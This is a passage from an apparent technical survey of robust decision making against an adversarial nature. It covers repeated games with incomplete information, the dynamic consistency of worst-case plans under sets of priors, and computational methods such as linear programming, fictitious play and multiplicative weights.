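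This step is easy to take without noticing. At each visit, the recursion that puts nature inside minimises a linear function of p, and the minimum over the whole interval always lies at 0 or 1. The recursion therefore gives the same result for the set {0, 1} as for the interval. Grand-Clément shows that for sets like these the recursion finds the best stationary policy, meaning the best of the policies that depend only on the current state and so cannot use the result of the first press.

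Even when p may take any value from 0 to 1, more than one policy is robust. Tossing a coin at every visit guarantees 2.368. Tossing once and then settling on a button guarantees the same amount, because p² + (1 − p)² is never below 1/2, and it earns more at every p other than 1/2. At p = 0.9, for example, it earns about 3.60, while tossing at every visit still earns 2.368. Nature's solution is p = 1/2, where all policies earn the same, so that solution gives no reason to prefer the better policy.

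### When the opponent knows the parameter

A closely related difficulty arises in repeated games with incomplete information, which Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler began to study in the 1960s. In the basic version, chance draws a parameter from a prior that both players know, and only one player learns the result. The two then play the same zero-sum game many times and see each other's moves. Here the uninformed player is the decision maker, who maximises, and the informed player is nature. (In most papers on these games the informed player maximises, so the formulas below reverse their signs.) Nature now acts at every stage, and its moves may reveal the parameter.

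The obvious recursion keeps track of a belief μ, the probability of each parameter given nature's moves so far. Let x be nature's plan for the current stage, with a separate lottery over moves for each parameter, and let y be the decision maker's lottery. With n stages left, the value is

V_n(μ) = min_x { max_y r(μ,x,y) + Σ_a P(a) V_{n−1}(μ_a) }

Here r is the expected payoff of the current stage, P(a) is the probability that nature makes move a, and μ_a is the belief after that move. By Bayes' rule, the probability of parameter k under μ_a is μ_k x_k(a)/P(a).

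This recursion gives the correct value of the game. *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information* (Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton, 2014) explains that it also gives optimal play for the informed player, but not for the uninformed one. This is because the updated belief in the formula depends on x, which nature knows and the decision maker does not. Also, y appears only in the current stage's payoff, so the recursion does not account for how the decision maker's lottery today should affect what they do tomorrow.

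Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, find the same pattern in a much broader class of games, where both players may influence a changing state and the less informed player may see only some of the opponent's actions. Their recursion tracks a belief based on what both players know. When one player knows the state and everything the other player knows, the recursion gives the value of the game and an equilibrium strategy for the more informed player.

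### A guard and a thief

A decision maker can go wrong by relying on the belief, as a two-night example shows. One of two shops keeps cash overnight, and a thief knows which one. Each night the thief enters one shop while a guard watches one. The guard's payoff is −1 if the thief enters the shop with the cash while the guard is at the other, and 0 otherwise. After each night the guard finds out which shop the thief entered, but not whether any money is missing.

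Suppose each shop is equally likely to have the cash. If the guard knows that the thief will go straight to the cash on both nights, the guard loses 1/2 on average on the first night, but learns where the cash is and loses nothing on the second. The thief does better to pick a shop at random on the first night. The guard then loses only 1/4 on average that night, but learns nothing, and loses another 1/2 on average when the thief goes to the cash on the second night. The guard's total payoff is −0.75, and the thief can do no more damage.

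Against this plan, the guard's belief is still 1/2 on the second night, whichever shop the thief entered first. Every guard policy earns −0.75, so every one is a best response, but their guarantees are very different.

| Guard's policy | Worst expected total |
|---|---|
| Watch shop 1 on both nights | −2 |
| Choose a shop by coin toss on both nights | −1 |
| Toss a coin on the first night, then return to the shop the thief entered with probability 3/4 | −0.75 |

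The guard who watches shop 1 does worst if the cash is in shop 2 and the thief goes there twice. Tossing a coin each night to choose which shop to watch is more careful, and it is the robust choice for a single night. But a thief who goes straight to the cash on both nights then succeeds half the time on each. The coin-tossing guard ignores where the thief went on the first night because that visit would have been uninformative under the thief's optimal plan.

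The robust policy uses the first visit without treating it as evidence. Suppose the thief entered shop 1. The guard has already lost 1/2 on average if the cash is in shop 1, and nothing if it is in shop 2. The guard should therefore protect shop 1 more heavily on the second night. If the guard watches shop 1 with probability 3/4, a second visit there loses another 1/4 on average if the cash is in shop 1, and a visit to shop 2 loses 3/4 if the cash is there. The worst expected total is −0.75 wherever the cash is.

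### What the decision maker has to track

De Meyer introduced a recursion for the uninformed player in 1996. It applies to what he called the dual game, in which the opponent chooses the parameter instead of leaving it to chance. Each parameter k has a number w_k, which the decision maker receives in addition to the ordinary payoffs if the opponent chooses k. (This "dual" is a modified game and should not be confused with nature's problem.)

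The recursion tracks a list of running totals, one for each parameter. Each total shows how much the decision maker would have earned so far, on average, if that parameter were the true one. With n stages left, the best final total that the decision maker can guarantee is

W_n(w) = max_y min_a W_{n−1}(w + g(a,y)), with W_0(w) = min_k w_k

where g(a,y) lists the expected payoff of the current stage under each parameter when nature makes move a and the decision maker uses lottery y. Everything in the formula is available to the decision maker, who sees a and chooses y. There is no need to guess nature's plan.

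For the guard, the totals start at (0, 0). After a coin toss on the first night, they become (−1/2, 0) if shop 1 is visited and (0, −1/2) if shop 2 is visited. The belief is 1/2 in both cases, but the totals differ, so the guard needs a different lottery on the second night in each case. Here, a decision maker who chooses any lottery that solves the maximisation at each stage ends up with a robust policy, even when several lotteries tie.

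Li and Shamma (2017), in *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games*, study a discounted version. They call each running total an "anti-discounted regret", although it is an accumulated payoff, not a shortfall from the best attainable payoff. After each stage they divide the totals by the discount factor, so the remaining game has the same form at every stage. They allow for an uninformed player who never sees the payoffs. For example, an attacker jamming a wireless network may see which channel the network uses but not how much data gets through.

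Neither player needs to remember the past actions of the uninformed player, here the guard. The guard has to know the probability with which they watched each shop on the first night, but not which shop they watched, because only the thief's moves can depend on where the cash is.

Running totals matter even if nature makes no moves after choosing the parameter. Suppose the decision maker bets twice on the same unknown state and learns nothing in between. Taking bet A and then bet B earns 10 in either state, without randomizing. This policy is robust because every policy earns 10 on average under the even prior, so none can guarantee more. Taking bet A twice is also a best response to that prior, but it earns nothing in state 2. The belief is 1/2 before each bet, so it gives no reason to switch after bet A. The decision maker should switch to bet B because the running totals are then 10 in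 state 1 and 0 in state 2.

The value of the dual game is related to the value of the original one by

W(w) = min_μ { V(μ) + Σ_k μ_k w_k }

If all the totals start at zero, the right-hand side is the smallest value of V over all priors, which is nature's problem. So a robust decision maker, who has no prior, is playing the dual game with zero starting totals. A decision maker who knows the prior can use the same recursion, but must choose starting totals that match the prior. Li and Shamma show that a suitable starting total for each parameter is minus the payoff that an optimal strategy guarantees under that parameter. These totals are hard to compute exactly when the game has no last stage, so Li and Shamma approximate the totals with a game of N stages. The resulting loss shrinks exponentially as N grows.

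*On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015) contrasts the informed player, who has to decide how quickly to reveal information, with the uninformed player, who needs a single strategy that does well under every parameter. The uninformed player's task is therefore closer to a problem with several objectives. The running totals keep these objectives separate, while a belief combines them into one weighted average.

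If both players have private information, neither can use the recursion on beliefs, because each update depends on the other player's strategy. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton extend the dual game to this case. When the players' private information is correlated, the decision maker must track the running totals, how likely each version of their own information is under each parameter, and an extra weight for each parameter, which Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton describe as the most surprising part of the result.

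Running totals also explain the coin toss in the two-button example. Starting with button 1 adds 0.9 to the total for p = 1 and nothing to the total for p = 0. From the second press on, the decision maker knows p and earns the maximum under either value, so the totals can be balanced only at the first press, and only by a lottery. This differs from two bets on the same state, where the second bet can balance the first.

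## Does the robust plan remain a best response after new information?

A robust plan fixes in advance what to do after each possible observation. The plan is dynamically consistent if the decision maker still wants to follow it once an observation arrives. A decision maker who has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule will always want to follow the plan, but one who has a set of priors may not, if they update every prior in the set and then take the worst case again.

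### A forecast that any observation overturns

*Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2014) gives an example in terms of losses, restated here as a forecasting problem with payoffs. It rains on two days out of three. A forecaster earns 1 for predicting the day's weather correctly and 0 otherwise. Before predicting, she sees whether a light is on, but she knows nothing about how the light is related to the rain. Nature may choose any joint distribution of light and weather in which the probability of rain is 2/3.

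The robust plan chosen in advance is to predict rain whatever the light shows. This earns 2/3 under every distribution, and no plan can guarantee more, because the light might be unrelated to the weather.

Now suppose the light is on. Under one possible distribution it comes on exactly when the day is dry, and under another it comes on only when it rains. After the forecaster updates every prior, the probability of rain can therefore be anything from 0 to 1. Predicting rain guarantees nothing, and the best she can do is toss a coin. The same is true if the light is off.

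| Prediction | Worst expected payoff before looking | Worst expected payoff after looking |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 2/3 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1/2 | 1/2 |

So she knows before she looks that she will abandon her plan, whatever she sees. Abandoning it lowers her average earnings from 2/3 to 1/2.

The loss arises because the worst cases for the two observations cannot both be true. When the light is on, the worst case is that it comes on exactly when the day is dry, but then predicting rain always succeeds when the light is off. When the light is off, the worst case is instead that it comes on exactly when it rains. Taking the worst case separately after each observation combines these two distributions and so treats rain as impossible whether the light is on or off, even though it rains on two days in three.

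Updating every prior separately can also prevent the decision maker from learning. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2018), Halpern and Leung give the example of a delivery robot that drops 1,000 cupcakes and breaks either one or ten. A passer-by reports that the first 100 are intact, which is more likely if only one is broken. But one prior gives probability 1 to one broken cupcake and the other gives probability 1 to ten, so updating changes neither and the robot learns nothing. Halpern and Leung add weights that depend on how probable the report was under each prior. If both weights start at 1, the weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The robot can now learn, but its plans may still change. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) shows that preferences under the same weighted-regret criterion can reverse when the decision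 maker learns something new.

### Two games with different timing

Grünwald and Halpern attribute the forecaster's change of mind to confusing two games. In the first, nature chooses a distribution before anyone sees the light and can't change it afterwards. In the second, nature chooses after both players see the light. The robust choice is to predict rain in the first game and to toss a coin in the second. Each recommendation holds both before and after the observation, as long as the forecaster doesn't switch games in between.

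Information can hurt the forecaster in the second game because nature gets it too. She can guarantee 2/3 if nobody looks at the light but only 1/2 if both players do, so she would give up as much as 1/6 to keep it covered. In the first game she can ignore the light, so seeing it cannot hurt her.

The first game seems to describe most physical uncertainty better, because whatever connects the light to the weather was there before the forecaster looked. But the guarantee of 2/3 is an average over both observations, and a forecaster who has seen the light on doesn't benefit from the correct predictions she would have made had it been off. If she cares only about today's prediction and considers every relation between light and weather possible, the coin toss is hard to dismiss.

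Grünwald and Halpern prove that ignoring the observation is robust in the first game if, for each probability of rain that nature may choose, nature could also make the observation unrelated to the weather. Without this condition, ignoring it may not be robust. Their counterexample is the Monty Hall problem. A car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the others to show a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins with probability 2/3, however the host chooses when both other doors hide goats.

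If switching carries a small penalty, the robust plan is still to always switch. But for a contestant who updates every prior, the probability that the car is behind door 1 may be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the host's habits. A contestant who then plans for the worst case in this range switches about half the time and wins with a probability of only about 1/2. A contestant who ignores the opened door stays with door 1 and wins with probability 1/3.

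### Updating the least favourable prior

Lim and Park prove that if the game has an equilibrium, a decision maker who updates the least favourable prior can keep to the robust plan, because the plan's action is a best response to the updated prior after almost every observation. "Almost every" refers to the probabilities this prior gives the data, so the result does not cover data that the prior rules out.

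The proof is by contradiction. Under the least favourable prior, a plan's expected payoff is the average of what its action earns after each possible observation. Suppose some other action did better than the robust plan's action after a set of observations with positive probability. Switching to that action after those observations, and leaving the rest of the plan unchanged, would produce a plan that earns more against the prior. This is impossible because the robust plan is a best response to that prior.

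In the weather example, the least favourable priors are those under which rain has a probability of at least 1/2 whether the light is on or off. For instance, if the light is unrelated to the weather, rain has a probability of 2/3 after either observation, so predicting rain is the best response. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014), Grünwald and Halpern likewise describe the robust plan as the result of updating one particular distribution that depends on the losses.

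As with the two bets, the least favourable prior depends on the payoffs and the available plans, so the updated prior does too. The result therefore shows that the plan is optimal under this belief, but not that anyone should hold it. Lim and Park propose using the updated prior to test the plan. If that prior looks absurd given the data, the decision maker has a reason to doubt the plan.

### A treatment with a 99% success rate

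One of their examples, taken from the econometrician Jörg Stoye, shows how badly a plan can fail this test. A planner choosing between an old and a new treatment wants to minimise the largest regret. In a trial, a fair coin assigns each patient to one of the treatments, which either succeeds or fails. Under the robust rule, each success of the new treatment and each failure of the old one counts as a vote for the new treatment, and every other result counts as a vote for the old. The planner chooses the treatment with more votes.

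Suppose the results are as follows.

| Treatment | Patients | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 1,000 | 550 | 450 |
| New | 100 | 99 | 1 |

The new treatment succeeded in 99% of cases and the old one in 55%. But the new treatment gets 99 + 450 = 549 votes and the old one gets 551, so the rule chooses the old treatment.

Lim and Park show that, with 1,100 patients, every least favourable prior assigns probability 1 to a difference of about 0.023 between the two success rates. With a smaller difference, choosing the worse treatment does little harm, and with a larger one, the trial usually shows which treatment is better. The observed difference is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.019. Updating cannot give any probability to differences that the prior excluded. One such prior sets the success rates at about 51.1% and 48.9% but leaves open which treatment has the higher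 rate. Updating it on these results gives the old treatment a 52% chance of being better.

A fair coin would practically never put only 100 of 1,100 patients in one group, so the rule's choice in this case hardly affects its guarantee. But Lim and Park find milder conflicts in real data. In an experiment in Saudi Arabia, researchers told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home, then offered to sign up the men's wives for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of 30 informed men accepted, and 1 of 16 uninformed men did. A one-sided test gives a p-value of 0.041 in favour of providing the information, but the vote is 24 to 22 against, so the robust rule withholds it.

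Lim and Park list 18 subgroups with this kind of conflict, only two of them significant at the 5% level. The subgroups overlap, and the data can be divided in many ways, so some of these results may be due to chance. A conflict also does not show which side is wrong. The robust rule often adopts a treatment when a conventional test would not, and in those cases Lim and Park attribute the conflict to the test being too cautious.

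### Committing to the plan

One response is to make the plan binding. The forecaster could keep her guarantee of 2/3 by handing her prediction to someone else before she looks at the light. Researchers do something similar when they publish an analysis plan before they collect data.

Committing to the plan preserves the whole advance guarantee, but in cases like the one above, the planner would have to give patients the treatment that appears much worse. The decision maker may also be unable to commit. Lim and Park mention a regulator that publishes its approval rule and then rejects a drug that meets every condition.

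### Enlarging the set of priors

In 2003, Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed requiring the set of priors to be rectangular. A set is rectangular if it contains every prior formed by taking the probabilities of the observations from one member and the probabilities after each observation from any other members. (Rectangular sets of transition laws apply the same idea.) A single prior in the set can then combine the worst cases after different observations. Grünwald and Halpern prove that if the set is rectangular and every prior gives every observation positive probability, a plan is robust in advance exactly when it is robust after each observation.

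A set that is not rectangular can be enlarged until it is, but this may change the advance plan. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives an example with three states and two actions. State R has a probability of at least 95%, and nature can divide the other 5% in any way. The decision maker learns whether the state is O before choosing.

| Action | O | L | R |
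|---|---|---|---|
| M | −1 | 0 | 101 |
| N | −1 | 101 | 100 |

In advance, nature does best to put its 5% on O, whichever action the decision maker plans. M then guarantees 95.90 and N guarantees 94.95, so M is robust. If O does not occur, nature's 5% may have been on L instead. M now guarantees only 95.95 and N guarantees 100, so the decision maker wants to switch. (A lottery that selects M with probability 1/102 guarantees very slightly more than N.)

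In the smallest rectangular set that contains these priors, nature may put 5% on O and then 5% of the remainder on L. The advance guarantee of M falls to 91.10 while that of N stays at 94.95, so the decision maker plans from the start to choose N, or the lottery very close to it. The plan is now consistent, but if the original set was right, making it consistent has lowered the guaranteed payoff by about 0.95.

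Using the smallest rectangular set does more harm in the weather example, because that set contains every joint distribution of light and weather, including those under which it never rains. It therefore ignores the one fact the forecaster knew. Tossing a coin becomes robust in advance, and her guarantee falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

Enlarging the set to make it rectangular isn't always necessary. Suppose it is either certain to rain or certain to stay dry, and the forecaster first sees an unrelated coin toss. Her set of priors is not rectangular, but the lottery over predictions that is robust after the toss is also robust before it. In games with several players, enlarging the set isn't always possible either. Aryal and Stauber show that if two players must hold the same set of priors about a third, and each treats the opponents' choices as independent, a set that is rectangular for one can fail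 to be rectangular for the other.

Lim and Park's own remedy also lets nature choose after the data arrive, but limits its choices differently. The planner specifies a distribution over possible data sets and, for each data set, a range of parameters such as a confidence interval. The planner then finds the worst case within each range and averages over the data sets. With a confidence interval centred on the estimated effect, minimising regret means choosing the new treatment whenever the estimate is positive, so the planner chooses the treatment with the 99% success rate. This rule's largest regret over all success rates is higher than the minimum achievable, but the difference disappears in large samples.

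### Updating in a way that protects the plan

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep the original set of priors and plan but change the updating rule. After an observation, the decision maker updates only some of the priors, chosen so that the planned action remains robust. In the weather example, a forecaster who sees the light on could keep the priors under which rain is still at least as likely as not. Predicting rain then guarantees at least 1/2 and remains her best choice.

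The decision maker may keep the least favourable prior, but Lim and Park note that updating it need not produce every posterior that would support the plan.

A drawback of this method is that the priors she takes seriously after an observation depend on what she had planned to do. Two people could start with the same set of priors, see the same light and end up with different sets, because they faced different payoffs or had adopted different plans. Someone who regards priors as a description of the evidence will find this strange. The method also keeps the planned action when the plan itself is the problem, as in the vote between treatments.

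### Planning against one's own later choices

A decision maker who cannot commit may instead predict their own later changes of mind and plan around them. *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (Auster, Che and Mierendorff, 2022) studies this approach in a problem that goes back to Wald, that of deciding how long to gather evidence before making an irreversible choice.

For example, suppose a company is testing a drug. If the drug works, conclusive proof arrives at an average rate of one per month. If it doesn't, proof never arrives. Testing costs 0.1 a month, and the company earns 1 if it markets a drug that works or abandons one that doesn't, and 0 otherwise. A company with a single prior would abandon the drug once the probability that it works fell to 0.1, since further testing would then cost as much as it was worth.

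Suppose the company considers any prior probability from 0.5 to 0.8 possible. Before testing starts, the worst case is 0.5, because the main danger is paying for tests of a useless drug. The robust plan is a best response to that prior. The company tests until the probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, which happens after 2.2 months without proof, and then abandons the drug. This plan guarantees 0.79.

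After 2.2 months without proof, the updated probabilities that the drug works range from 0.1 to 0.31. The main danger is now abandoning a drug that works, so the worst case is 0.31. Leaving aside the money already spent, stopping guarantees 0.69, while testing for another 1.4 months guarantees 0.80. The company therefore continues until even the highest probability has fallen to 0.1, after 3.6 months in total. At the start, a plan to test for that long guaranteed only 0.76.

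Auster and colleagues model a decision maker who foresees this and treats each later self as another player. The later selves still test for too long. An earlier self may respond by stopping too soon, around when the worst case switches from the lowest probability to the highest. It stops at random, at a rate chosen to hedge against both dangers. The same company could therefore decide too soon in one trial and wait too long in another.

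A wider set of priors strengthens both effects. If the set is wide enough, the expected testing time rises as the drug becomes less likely to work, whereas a company with a single prior would test for less time. The decision maker will now follow their plan, but it can guarantee less than the plan they would have committed to.

The decision maker behaves differently in a time-consistent model with a rectangular set. In *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency* (2017), the decision maker can sample from an ambiguous urn before betting on it or on an urn with known odds. More ambiguity leads to more sampling up to a threshold, beyond which the decision maker bets on the urn with known odds without sampling.

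### Learning from a source of unknown quality

*Learning Against Nature* (Che, Li and Luo, 2026) solves a learning problem in which nature has to choose before the data arrive. A state is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The decision maker sees n signals, each correct with probability π, but knows only that π lies between 1/2 (pure noise) and 1 (always correct). After seeing the signals, the decision maker reports a probability that the state is 1. Regret is the expected squared difference between this report and the report of someone who knew π.

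Che and colleagues use regret because the payoff criterion makes the problem trivial. Under that criterion, nature would choose π = 1/2, and the decision maker would ignore the data. If nature could choose π after seeing the signals rather than before, more data would not reduce the largest regret, since nature could fit the quality of the source to each sample.

With one signal, nature chooses π = 1/2 or π = 1 with equal probability, and the decision maker reports 3/4 after a signal for state 1 and 1/4 after a signal for state 0. This is an equilibrium because each strategy is a best response to the other. The decision maker's best report after a signal for state 1 is 3/4, the average of nature's two values. That report is 1/4 away from both values, so either one gives a regret of 1/16, and any π between them would give less.

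With three or more signals, nature no longer uses π = 1, because perfect signals would be too easy to recognise. Che and colleagues show that for large n it uses noise with probability of about 0.524, and otherwise chooses

π = 1/2 + 0.799/√n

With 10,000 signals, the better source is therefore right only 50.8% of the time. The rate 1/√n keeps the problem equally hard as n grows. The better source moves the expected number of signals for state 1 up or down by 0.799√n, and the standard deviation is about √n/2, so the shift is about 1.6 standard deviations however large the sample.

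When π approaches 1/2 at the rate 1/√n, regret stays positive however much data arrive. If π approached 1/2 faster, the signals would become useless even to someone who knew π, who would then report 1/2, as would someone who didn't. If it approached more slowly, both would learn the state. Regret would vanish in either case. Che and colleagues prove that the 1/√n rate also applies with any finite set of signals and any scoring rule for which an honest report is the only best one.

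This does not mean that the robust decision maker never learns. If π is fixed at any value above 1/2, their report approaches the truth, but slowly. The expected squared error shrinks like

exp(−3.196(2π − 1)√n)

while for someone who knows π it shrinks exponentially in n. To square this factor, the robust decision maker needs four times as many signals, where exponential learning needs only twice as many.

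With a large sample, the robust decision maker also draws too weak a conclusion. Suppose 60 of 100 signals favour state 1. Someone who knew that π was 0.6 would report a probability of 0.9997. The large-sample formula for the robust report gives about 0.88, because it allows for the possibility that the source is noise or only slightly better than noise.

The robust report is the posterior probability under nature's prior, as Lim and Park's result requires. A decision maker who updated that prior would therefore have no reason to deviate from the report. But this prior, too, depends on the planned sample size, so someone who has seen 100 signals and then learns that 9,900 more are coming would need a different prior for the same source. Che and colleagues leave signals that arrive one at a time to future work.

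## How is a best-response equilibrium computed, and how is a solution checked?

The obvious way to look for two strategies that are best responses to each other is to alternate. We start with any action, find nature's best response to it, then find the decision maker's best response to that, and repeat until neither strategy changes. If the process stops, the last pair is an equilibrium.

Alternating best responses may never stop. With the two bets at s = 4, the process cycles through bet A, state 2, bet B and state 1. It never reaches the even lottery because each step returns a single action or a single state. Starting at the even lottery doesn't help, because both states are then best responses for nature, and if the program picks state 1, the decision maker's best response is bet A.

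### A pair of linear programmes

When there are finitely many actions and parameters and both players may randomise, a linear programme solves the game exactly. This is a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. For the two bets, the decision maker chooses the probabilities x_A, x_B and x_S of the three actions, and a number v that the lottery must guarantee:

maximise v

subject to 10x_A + 4x_S ≥ v (state 1)

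10x_B + 4x_S ≥ v (state 2)

x_A + x_B + x_S = 1, with no probability below zero

Adding the constraints for the two states gives 2v ≤ 10 − 2x_S, so v is at most 5. It reaches 5 only if x_S = 0 and x_A = x_B = 1/2.

Nature chooses the probability p of state 1 and a number w that no action may exceed:

minimise w

subject to 10p ≤ w (bet A)

10(1 − p) ≤ w (bet B)

4 ≤ w (safe action)

0 ≤ p ≤ 1

Adding the constraints for the two bets gives w ≥ 5, with equality only at p = 1/2.

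Each programme is the Lagrangian dual of the other, so the multipliers in one are the solution of the other. In nature's programme, the multipliers on the three actions are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is the robust lottery. Solving nature's programme therefore gives the robust lottery, but one has to read it from the multipliers instead of taking a best response to p = 1/2.

Older efficient methods can need more arithmetic steps when the payoffs have more digits, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes that dependence.

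A linear programme needs the whole payoff table, which may be too large to write down. The double oracle method, which Wilder describes, starts with a few strategies for each player and solves that small game. It then adds each player's best response to the other's strategy in that solution, and repeats until neither best response improves that player's payoff. This works well if the equilibrium uses few strategies. In the two-bet example, the method starts with the safe action and state 1, adds bet A, then state 2, then bet B, and so ends up solving the full game.

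### Fictitious play

Fictitious play also uses best responses, but each player responds to the average of the other's past choices. George Brown proposed it in 1949, and Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that it works in finite zero-sum games, according to the short history in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026). It goes as follows:

1. The decision maker picks any action.
2. Nature picks a best response to the lottery that selects each action as often as the decision maker has picked it so far.
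3. The decision maker picks a best response to the prior that gives each parameter its share of nature's choices so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and report both sets of frequencies.

For the two bets, if ties go to bet A and state 1, the choices are the same as in the cycle A, state 2, B, state 1. The latest choice is always a single bet, which guarantees nothing, but the reported frequencies approach the equilibrium of 1/2 for each bet and each state.

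Averaging the original cycle does not work in general. If bet A pays 20 in state 1 instead of 10, alternating best responses still gives the same cycle, and averaging it gives the even lottery, which guarantees only 5. Under fictitious play, the decision maker repeats A, B, B while nature repeats state 2, state 2, state 1. The decision maker's frequencies approach 1/3 for bet A and 2/3 for bet B, which is the robust lottery and guarantees 6.67.

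Robinson's proof guarantees only slow convergence. With m actions and n parameters, it bounds the error after t rounds by a multiple of t^(−1/(m+n−2)), as Wang (2025) notes in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*. With ten of each, halving that bound would take about 262,000 times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks like 1/√t, in which case halving it would take four times as many rounds.

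Constantinos Daskalakis and Qinxuan Pan found a counterexample in 2014, a larger version of the two bets with n states and n bets, each paying only in its own state. Fictitious play converges slowly in this game if an adversary breaks the ties. Wang then built a game with ten options for each player in which ties occur only at the first step and the error shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3). *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the exponent can be arbitrarily close to zero, even without ties.

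These are worst cases, and fictitious play can do very well on practical problems. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (Guggenberger and Huang, 2025) uses it to choose between treatments after a trial. The decision maker picks a rule that assigns a treatment to every possible trial result, nature picks the success rates from a grid, and the payoff is minus the regret. With 300 observations of each treatment, there are more than 10^13,600 deterministic rules, even after allowing for symmetry.

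No computer could list these rules, but finding a best response to a given prior is easy. For each possible trial result, Bayes' rule gives the expected success rate of each treatment, and the decision maker chooses the higher one. After 2,000 rounds and 51 minutes on a desktop computer, the largest regret was 0.006939. The known minimum is 0.006940. (The computed figure can be slightly lower because a grid may miss the exact worst case.)

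Guggenberger and Huang change the method by giving recent choices more weight than a plain average would, which seems to speed up convergence. They also keep the rule with the lowest maximum regret found so far, because the averaged rule can get worse from one round to the next. They do not prove a general limit on the number of rounds.

### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights, also called the Hedge algorithm, does come with such a limit. In *Epsilon-Minimax and Epsilon-Maximin Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025) apply it to statistical decisions. They work with losses, which are translated into payoffs here. Each of I actions starts with weight 1, and every round has three steps:

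1. The decision maker uses a lottery x_t whose probabilities are proportional to the weights.
2. Nature picks a best response θ_t to that lottery.
3. The weight of each action a is multiplied by exp(ηu(a,θ_t)), where η is a small positive number called the step size. Actions that would have paid well at θ_t therefore become more likely.

After T rounds, the algorithm reports the average of the lotteries, x̄. The frequencies of nature's replies form a prior, q.

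The proof compares the lotteries with each fixed action. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and M, and call M − u the loss. Multiplying each weight by exp(−η × loss) instead leads to the same probabilities. The total weight then starts at I, and each round multiplies it by at most

exp(−η × (the lottery's expected loss) + η²M²/2)

The total after T rounds is also at least the weight of any single action, which is exp(−η × (that action's total loss)). Taking logarithms and dividing by Tη shows that, against nature's actual replies, the lotteries earned on average at least as much as any fixed action, minus an error of at most

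M²η/2 + ln(I)/(Tη)

The first term is the cost of reacting too strongly to each reply, and the second is the cost of moving too slowly away from equal weights. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

η = (1/M)√(2 ln(I)/T)

and an error of M√(2 ln(I)/T). With three actions, M = 10 and T = 10,000, the error is at most about 0.15. Halving it takes four times as many rounds. The number of actions matters much less, since a million actions would raise the bound only to about 0.53.

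The next step explains why the average lottery is nearly robust. Write e for the error bound. Then

min_θ u(x̄,θ) ≥ (1/T) Σ_t min_θ u(x_t,θ) = (1/T) Σ_t u(x_t,θ_t) ≥ max_a u(a,q) − e

The first inequality holds because nature must choose one θ against the average lottery, but could choose a different one against each x_t. The equality holds because θ_t is a best response to x_t, and the last inequality is the comparison with fixed actions. So the guarantee of x̄ is within e of the best payoff against q. The value of the game lies between these two numbers, so x̄ is a nearly robust lottery and q is a nearly least favourable prior.

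This argument does not cover the last lottery. For the two bets at s = 4, the probability of the safe action shrinks towards zero, but the lottery keeps switching between choosing the bets with equal probability and choosing bet A with probability 0.504, because each small move towards one bet makes nature choose the state where that bet loses. The switching does little harm here because the steps are small. The average lottery guarantees about 4.95, and nature's replies are split evenly between the states, so the actual gap is about 0.05, a third of the bound.

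Aradillas Fernández and colleagues call a decision rule ε-minimax if its worst-case loss is within ε of the smallest possible. To reach a chosen ε, one sets η = ε/M² and runs

T = 2M² ln(I)/ε²

rounds, rounded up. No method that uses only the same kind of information can do much better in general, because the number of rounds must grow at least in proportion to M²/ε² unless ε is very small. Randomising can even save work. With a million rules, losses between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, about 11,000 worst-case calculations are enough to find a nearly robust lottery, whereas finding the best single rule by checking each one takes a million.

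### Checking a candidate pair

It is easy to check a proposed solution without knowing how anyone found it. Take any lottery x for the decision maker and any prior q for nature, and compute two numbers: the worst-case payoff of x and the best payoff any action earns against q. Then

min_θ u(x,θ) ≤ robust value ≤ nature's value ≤ max_a u(a,q)

The outer inequalities follow from the definitions of the two values. The difference between the two ends is therefore an upper bound on how much another lottery could improve the guarantee and how much another prior could improve nature's result. It is zero exactly when x and q are best responses to each other.

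The table applies this check to the two bets at s = 4.

| Lottery | Worst-case payoff | Nature's p | Best payoff against p | Difference | True shortfall of the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B with equal probability | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 0.52, B with 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.51 | 5.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A with probability 0.52, B with 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.7 | 7 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet A | 0 | 0.501 | 5.01 | 5.01 | 5 |

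A small difference proves that both strategies are good, but a large one doesn't show which strategy is poor. For example, the third row differs from the second only in having a worse prior; the lottery is the same. If the decision maker cannot randomise, the difference never falls below the duality gap, which is 1 here.

The check can also serve as a program's stopping rule. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues test their algorithm on the problem of a policy maker deciding whether to introduce a policy. An experiment elsewhere estimates the policy's effect with a standard error of 1, but the effect in the target population may differ from the effect in the experiment by up to 3. The smallest possible worst-case regret is known to be 1.5.

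The policy maker can randomise over 501 rules of the form "introduce the policy if the estimate is above c". For ε = 0.15, the formula requires 9,974 rounds, which took about four minutes to run and gave a rule with a worst-case regret of 1.5002. The check would have shown after two rounds that the error was below 0.15.

### Why an accurate prior does not certify an action

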